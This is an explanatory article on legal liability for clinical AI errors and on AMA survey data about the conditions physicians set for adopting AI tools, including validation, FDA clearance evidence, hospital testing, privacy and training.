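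An AI tool can be quite good even if half its alarms are false, though it may sound useless to a juror. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI catches 45 of them but raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 950. It will flag about 93 scans, and about half of those alarms will be false. The patient's lawyer could say the same tool catches 90% of bleeds. Hearing one figure rather than the other could therefore influence the verdict, but jurors can't tell from either figure alone whether the radiologist was careless.

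How a radiologist uses AI also matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury.

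In one version, the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result. In the other, he read it first without AI and then again with it. Participants sided with the patient less often when he read the scan twice. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports a relative difference of almost 50%.

The second reading did not help this patient, since the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Jurors presumably took the second reading as evidence of effort. That is reasonable up to a point, because a radiologist who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's result is less likely to accept that result without question. But double reading takes time, and a hospital that adopts it for legal protection could slow care without finding more bleeds.

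Participants in these experiments individually judged short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate, so the percentages are not forecasts of verdicts. The experiments also covered only missed findings. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm from the AI can also harm a stroke patient by depriving him of the clot-dissolving drug. If jurors are more forgiving of that mistake, physicians have a legal incentive to accept the AI's findings even when they doubt them.

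### Gaps in malpractice insurance

The Alabama case and the mock trials don't show how often patients sue over AI, how much insurers pay, or whether a given physician has coverage. Coverage depends on the wording of the physician's policy.

An ordinary malpractice policy covers negligence in a physician's professional work. Unless it excludes AI, it should normally cover a negligent decision that involved AI, just as it would cover one that involved a textbook. Physicians' wish for coverage under their "standard" insurance is therefore realistic for most clinical errors, but the policy may not cover some claims.

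Contracts create the most avoidable gap in physicians' insurance coverage. A vendor may ask a medical practice to indemnify it, that is, to promise to pay the vendor's losses if a patient sues. Malpractice policies commonly exclude liability that a physician assumes only by contract, so a solo physician who clicks through a vendor's terms could have to pay those losses herself. Cohen points out that such agreements can also complicate the patient's lawsuit, as the parties blame each other and fight over who reimburses whom.

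Physicians may also face government penalties over their AI tools. In 2024 HHS issued a nondiscrimination rule that also covers clinical algorithms. The AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* objected that the rule creates new liability for physicians whose AI tools cause discriminatory harm, although it found the final version much more permissive than the original proposal. The rule requires reasonable efforts to deal with such harm, which is hard for a physician to do alone because bias usually shows up only when someone compares results across many patients.

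Insurers have also begun to limit their exposure to AI in policies other than malpractice coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, which AI vendors and hospitals also buy. Before using an AI tool, physicians should ask their own insurers in writing whether it is covered.

### The AMA's liability proposals

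The AMA has long wanted to limit physicians' liability for AI. In principles approved in 2023, it said this liability should be "limited" and follow "current legal approaches to medical liability", according to Medical Economics. In its recommendations for the 2025 federal AI action plan, the AMA called liability a top concern for physicians and argued that the law should apportion it appropriately.

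On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a framework for clinical AI liability. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) says it builds on the AMA's recent guidance on how organizations should govern clinical AI. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA mainly argues that physicians should not have to keep AI from harming patients when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it.

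In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to put this into effect. Bettelheim lists its main demands:

- Physicians should not be liable when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.
- Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors if they required the use of a particular product.

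The AMA's position on liability has changed considerably since 2023. It then wanted to keep the current legal approach, under which a physician who unreasonably follows bad advice from AI is negligent. It now wants manufacturers and vendors, and possibly health systems, to be held responsible in such cases, instead of the physician facing a malpractice claim.

How much protection this would give depends on what "as intended" means. A vendor's instructions will usually tell physicians to check the output. If checking is part of the intended use, a physician who signs an AI note without reading it would not be protected, and the vendor would have a reason to write instructions too demanding to follow. Without that requirement, the law would protect careless physicians along with careful ones. A legislature would have to define the term, because otherwise vendors would define it in their contracts,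 as the developer in the Alabama case did.

Disclosure could also backfire on physicians. A physician who knew that a tool often misses bleeds in older patients will find it harder to defend relying on it for an 80-year-old. But the mock-juror experiment suggests that error rates can help a physician who overrode the AI. Disclosure is still worth having, because physicians can't use a tool well without knowing where it fails.

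Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 took opposing approaches to developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would have given developers conditional immunity if they published information about their models, while leaving physicians and other professionals responsible for how they used the models. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would have treated AI systems as products, making it easier for patients to sue developers. The AMA's proposal is much closer to the AI LEAD Act.

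Other groups also want someone else to bear more of the burden. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, as in the debate over FDA rules. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI devices and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### Whether a shield would make physicians less careful

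The opposing view is that the physician should remain fully responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license physicians, advised in 2024 that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. Holding the physician responsible helps patients because they know whom to sue if they are injured and don't need to prove anything about how the AI works. It also gives the physician, who might have to pay damages, a reason to check the AI's work.

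A shield would weaken that reason, and the AMA's version could make following AI legally safer than disagreeing with it. In the blood thinner example, a physician who follows the AI's wrong advice not to prescribe would be protected because the AI product contributed to the stroke, but one who overrides correct advice to prescribe would not be, because the mistake was her own. This would be especially unhelpful because physicians already trust AI too readily when it is wrong, and the AMA itself wants them to oversee it.

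It is hard to know how much difference this would make. Most patients injured by negligence never sue, and insurance usually pays when they do, so the threat of a lawsuit already has little influence on any single decision. If legislators wrote a shield against lawsuits narrowly, a licensing board could still discipline a physician who routinely signed notes without reading them, and her hospital could still dismiss her. But boards mostly act on complaints, which depend on somebody noticing the problem.

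The AMA's best argument is that the people who design or require a tool can often prevent its errors more easily than the people who use it. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that it "seems misguided" to place all the liability on the end user when a developer, vendor or purchaser is often in a better position to prevent errors. In the AMA's 2024 survey, 65% of physicians had no direct influence on technology decisions in their practice, up from 52% the year before.

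This reply is persuasive only for some errors. A physician can easily see that a scribe recorded the wrong drug, but the developer can't, because it doesn't know what the patient said. No physician can tell from her own patients that a model misses most cases of sepsis, but the developer or the hospital could find out with an audit. Making physicians pay for the second kind of error would not prevent it, since their only alternative was not to use the model.

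Negligence law already roughly distinguishes AI errors that a careful physician would have caught from those that nobody at the bedside could notice, because physicians are liable only for what a competent colleague would have done better. When nobody could have noticed the error, a liability shield would mainly spare physicians the time and distress of defending themselves, a real benefit but a much smaller one than the AMA's campaign might suggest. The shield would change the outcome for errors that a careful physician would have caught, but the argument for it is weak in those cases.

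A liability shield conditional on reasonable checking would solve the incentive problem, but courts would then have to decide whether the physician's checking was reasonable, which is close to what they do in malpractice cases today.

The AMA's case is strongest for mandatory tools. Suppose a hospital requires its radiologists to use an AI system and raises their quota because the system is supposed to save time. A radiologist who now has 30 seconds less for each scan may miss something she would have caught before. The hospital chose the software and set the pace, so it can prevent the error by changing either. She can prevent it only by falling behind or refusing to use the system, and either could get her fired. Making the hospital pay for such errors would give it a reason to find out how much time the quota leaves for checking.

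Patients harmed by an AI error can collect compensation only if the liable party has the money to pay. Physicians normally have insurance, but a small AI company may have neither insurance nor assets, so the AMA's demand for mandatory developer insurance is important. If a state protected physicians but let developers disclaim responsibility in their licensing agreements, a patient with a valid complaint could be legally unable to collect from anyone.

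## What physicians require of an AI tool before they adopt it

In the AMA's 2026 survey, 1,490 physicians rated how important each of 21 conditions, including malpractice coverage, would be to their adopting AI. Some conditions describe the tool itself and others describe how a practice introduces it. The scale ran from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important), and the AMA counted a 4 or 5 as important.

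A majority of physicians rated 19 of the 21 conditions as important, so a high score doesn't set a condition apart. Physicians could rate every condition as important because they didn't have to choose between, say, a well-tested tool that works badly with the EHR and an untested one that works well with it. The order of the conditions is therefore more informative than the percentages.

The most common requirement was validation, with 88% of physicians saying it was important that a trusted entity validate the tool's safety and efficacy and monitor them over time. Privacy assurances from the physician's own practice or hospital and its EHR vendor followed at 86%. The AMA lists a designated channel for reporting problems, malpractice coverage and EHR integration next, without percentages. The two conditions that fell short of a majority were a recommendation from leaders in the physician's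 practice or specialty (48%) and use by other physicians they know (44%).

Validation and privacy are nearly tied. Seventy percent of physicians gave privacy a 5, the highest rating, and 66% gave validation a 5, so privacy would have come first if the AMA had counted only 5s.

Colleagues may have more influence than their low score suggests, since people don't always notice what persuaded them. When the AMA asked which two resources would help most in evaluating or implementing AI, 24% of physicians chose access to experts or to practices that had succeeded with it, and 33% chose clinical evidence. Physicians may not care much that a colleague uses a tool but still want that colleague's advice on making it work.

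| Condition rated important | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation by a trusted entity | 84% | 82% | 88% |
| Privacy assured by the practice and EHR vendor | 87% | 85% | 86% |
| Designated feedback channel | not offered | 88% | not printed |
| Support for and integration with the EHR | 84% | 84% | not printed |

The AMA added "monitored over time" to the validation item in 2024, so the 2023 figure is not strictly comparable. The wording then stayed the same, and by 2026 the item had risen six points, from a tie for seventh place to first. That rise is larger than chance would usually produce. Perhaps more physicians had seen AI make mistakes by then, but the AMA published nothing that would test this.

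Views on privacy barely changed. The table's 2024 figure comes from Lozovatsky. The AMA press release *Physician enthusiasm grows for health care AI* gives 87% for 2024, probably by mistake, since 87% is the 2023 figure.

### Who the trusted entity could be

The AMA did not define "a trusted entity", and physicians probably had different ones in mind. When the AMA asked physicians in 2023 what information about a tool would be useful, 78% said evidence that it had worked in similar practices, 73% said its regulatory status, and 70% said an evaluation by their specialty society.

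The AMA's delegates decided in 2025 that only independent third parties, such as regulators or specialty societies, and not the tool's developer, should judge whether an AI tool can explain its output, according to the AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*. In June 2026 the AMA committed to working with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for evaluation and validation. Physicians are therefore asking for validation before the profession has agreed on what it should involve.

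Four kinds are available today, and they test different things:

| Kind of validation | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | Whether a device is comparable to one already on the market | Whether patients do better |
| Peer-reviewed trial | Whether the tool helped the people in the trial | Other settings and later versions |
| A hospital's local test | Whether the tool is accurate for that hospital's patients | Rare errors and effects on health |
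| Certification of a hospital | Whether the hospital has sound procedures for AI | Whether any particular tool works |

### What FDA clearance shows

Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that this route does not require prospective testing on people. Gaps in evidence can also build up, because a second company can compare its product with a device cleared on thin evidence, and a third can compare its own with the second.

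In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main outcome was something patients directly experience, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

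The count of three understates the evidence. The researchers found trials mainly through links in FDA summaries, so they will have missed some, and they excluded studies of accuracy. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* used a looser standard and found a clinical performance study for about half of devices. Manufacturers stated that they had done none for a quarter of devices. Most of the studies used existing data, and only 2% involved randomized trials. Clearance therefore gives physicians some evidence that a device is accurate, but seldom evidence that it improves patients' health.

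Recall rates give some idea of how much a clinical study adds. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but the gap shrank once the researchers accounted for other differences, such as whether the software came with hardware. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated one-year recall risk was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, though both estimates were very uncertain.

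The same data better support monitoring. Half of the recalls came more than 458 days after authorization, so a single check before sale would have been too early to reveal many of the problems. The most commonly reported type of problem with recalled devices involved how people used them, which a test of the software alone can't detect.

Most of the AI that physicians use probably never goes through FDA review at all.

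### Trials of software that keeps changing

The AMA asked 422 physicians who wanted clinical evidence to choose the two kinds they look for most. Half chose peer-reviewed literature and 40% chose US clinical trials. In 2023 the figures were 57% and 55%, and only 21% chose approval by the FDA or another certifying body.

The 15-point fall for US trials is too large to be due to chance, but the AMA may have changed the answer options. The three answers it published for 2026 add up to 114 of a possible 200 points, so many of the physicians' choices were answers it did not publish.

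Few physicians seem to want to assess the evidence themselves. About 211 of the 1,262 who answered the question about helpful resources, or roughly a sixth, chose peer-reviewed literature, although others might have chosen it too if the AMA had asked them. But 88% wanted a trusted entity to validate the tool. This preference is sensible, since a physician who spends 35 hours a week on patient care can't review the literature on every product.

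The preference for US trials can also be reasonable, because some results, such as the reduced workload in the Swedish mammography trial, depend on how a country organizes care.

A bigger problem is that developers replace their models faster than researchers can test them. The British experiment on lay people's use of chatbots, published in 2026, tested models from 2024. A physician who insisted on a published trial of the exact version she uses could almost never use a language model.

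Some findings stay valid longer than others, though. An error rate applies to one version and can change with the next update. But the British participants' habit of leaving out important symptoms comes from people, so it will probably persist until chatbots get better at asking about them. Trials of scribes also show whether automated notes can relieve exhaustion, even if the product has changed since. A hospital could rely on trials to decide whether a use is worthwhile, then check accuracy on the same test cases after every update.

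### How often hospitals test tools themselves

A tool that works well in a published study can perform much worse elsewhere, even if nobody changes the software. Suppose an AI tool examines photographs of skin lesions, catching 90% of cancers and raising a false alarm on 20% of harmless lesions. In a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 lesions are cancer, it flags 340 lesions, and 180 of them (53%) are cancer. In a family practice where 20 of every 1,000 are cancer, it flags 214, and 18 of them (8%) are cancer, so the physician would have to refer about 12 patients to find one cancer.

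A local test can reveal such differences before patients depend on the tool, and it can identify a very bad model with few cases. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that Epic's sepsis model, which missed two-thirds of episodes, also generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. In a test on 50 past sepsis cases, the model would probably have caught about 17. That result would be enough to reject it, although 50 cases would be too few to detect a small decline in performance or a difference between groups of patients.

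Predictive AI estimates risks, such as the chance that a patient will develop sepsis. The best national figures on how many hospitals with predictive AI tested it come from a 2024 American Hospital Association survey, reported in the federal data brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*.

| Check, 2024 | At least some models | All or most models | Don't know |
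|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Testing is becoming more thorough. In 2023, 63% of hospitals had checked all or most models for accuracy and 44% for bias. But some respondents answered "don't know", which is worrying because the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT. If that person doesn't know whether the models were tested for bias, a physician on the wards is unlikely to find out.

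In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analyzed responses to the same survey from a somewhat broader group of hospitals. Only 46.7% of these hospitals did all three checks on most or all of their predictive models, and 32.6% did not do any of the checks on that many.

These figures cover predictive AI, but generative AI has spread faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 73% used ambient documentation. Counting only tools built into the EHR, as the 2024 survey did, generative AI use nearly doubled, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The paper describes the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 77% also includes tools outside the EHR.

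Generative AI is also harder to test locally, because someone has to compare each draft note with the conversation. Hospitals that did all three checks on their predictive models may have been more cautious about adopting generative AI. By 2024, 40% of them had adopted it and another 40% planned to within a year. Adoption was 61% among hospitals that did one check and 55% among those that did two. Hospitals that did not consistently do any of the checks had the lowest adoption, at 28%, so hospitals that tested less were not generally earlier to adopt it.

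Small practices can do much less. The family physician with the skin tool might need years to see 20 cancers, so she has to rely on somebody else's test.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for how hospitals manage AI. It covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and staff training, but it does not validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH becomes first health system to earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced the first award in July. Certification could reassure physicians that their hospital has a process for catching bad tools, but they would still have to ask what that process found about the tool they use.

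### Influence over adoption

Physicians also want a say in which tools their practices adopt. In 2026, 55% wanted their practice to consult them about AI and another 30% wanted responsibility for adopting it.

The AMA lists influence over technology decisions among the subjects of its 2026 questionnaire but published no results on it, so the latest figures are from 2024.

The gap between the influence physicians wanted and what they had was smaller than the 65% without direct influence suggests. In 2024, 31% wanted responsibility for AI decisions, and 35% had at least an equal share of influence over technology. Another 36% had no direct influence, but their practice considered their opinion, which is roughly what the 52% who wanted to be consulted had in mind. The clearest shortfall was among the 29% who had no influence at all, up from 20% in 2023, since only 9% of physicians would have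 been content to hear about a decision afterward.

A decline in practice ownership can't explain much of this change, since owners fell only from 28% to 26% of respondents. Health systems may have centralized their purchasing, but the AMA did not ask why physicians had less influence.

Asking physicians for input could make AI tools safer as well as more popular. Physicians who will use a tool are well placed to predict problems that are easy to miss in an accuracy test, such as an alert that arrives too late or one that a busy colleague will click past.

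According to Lozovatsky, 74% of physicians said in 2024 that being able to opt in or out of new AI tools was very or extremely important. The largest group, 43%, preferred that their practice turn AI on by default and let them opt out. Another 30% preferred to make a one-time choice, and 19% only wanted to know when AI was in use.

### Training

In 2024, 84% of physicians said proper training on the AI tools they use was important to adopting them. In 2026, 73% of respondents had received some AI training from any source, which could mean a single online course. Only about 8% of all respondents, or 11% of those with any training, had received "a lot". Almost everyone (92%) wanted more training.

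Physicians most often got their AI training from an employer, which leaves out those who work for themselves. Only about 55% of solo practitioners appear to have had any training, compared with at least 71% in each of the other groups the AMA charted. Solo practitioners also have no hospital committee to test tools for them, so they have the least help judging AI.

Among physicians, 49% wanted to learn about AI as part of their EHR training, 46% on the job, and 39% in a practice environment where they could experiment. Only 14% wanted AI companies to train them. That is consistent with their wish for independent validation, but the company usually knows its product's controls best, so a hospital could have the company teach the controls and its own physicians explain where the tool fails.

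### Stated conditions and actual use

By 2026, 72% of physicians were using AI for at least one listed task, and 88% considered validation by a trusted entity important. If both percentages describe the same population of physicians, at least 60% used AI and considered such validation important. Many of them were probably using tools that no independent body had validated for their setting.

The AMA calls validation and privacy "prerequisites" for adoption, but physicians only rated how important they were. Physicians' use of AI suggests that many treat them as preferences. In all three surveys, between 82% and 88% of physicians considered each one important, while AI use nearly doubled. Validation and local testing did not improve nearly enough in that time to explain the growth.

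Many tools meet some of these conditions. An ambient scribe provided by a hospital usually comes with a privacy contract and a connection to the EHR, and researchers have tested several scribes in randomized trials. A public chatbot on a physician's phone has none of these safeguards, though they matter less for general questions. In some cases, the hospital rather than the physician decided to adopt the tool.

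Another explanation is that physicians apply their conditions mainly to riskier uses. Lozovatsky concluded from the 2024 survey that unmet needs were holding back adoption "especially among higher risk use cases". The 2026 results fit this. The share of physicians using AI for research summaries tripled to 39%, while the share using it for help with diagnosis rose only from 12% to 17%. Among physicians who considered each task relevant to their practice, 70% were using AI for research summaries or expected to within the year, compared with 45% for help with diagnosis. Richwine and colleagues think hospitals adopted generative AI quickly because they saw its administrative uses as less risky.

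This evidence is only suggestive, because research summaries are also cheaper and easier to get than diagnostic software. The AMA could test the explanation by asking physicians to rate the conditions separately for an AI scribe and a diagnostic tool.

If physicians do apply their conditions this way, they are right to demand less evidence for safer uses, but they may misjudge which uses are safe. Hospitals were more likely to test models that predict inpatients' risks than those that automate billing or identify outpatients for follow-up. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* quotes the researchers, who suspected "a misperception that administrative applications of AI are lower risk".

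How much validation a tool needs should depend on how much harm an error could do and how likely someone is to catch it in time. Discharge instructions, for example, are the second most common use of AI in the AMA survey. If AI drafts instructions telling a patient to take a blood thinner twice a day instead of once, and the physician signs them without noticing, the patient has no reason to doubt them and could bleed badly. An error that sounds more serious, such as wrongly suggesting that a patient might have a rare disease, is more likely to be caught because a physician would normally order a test before acting on it.
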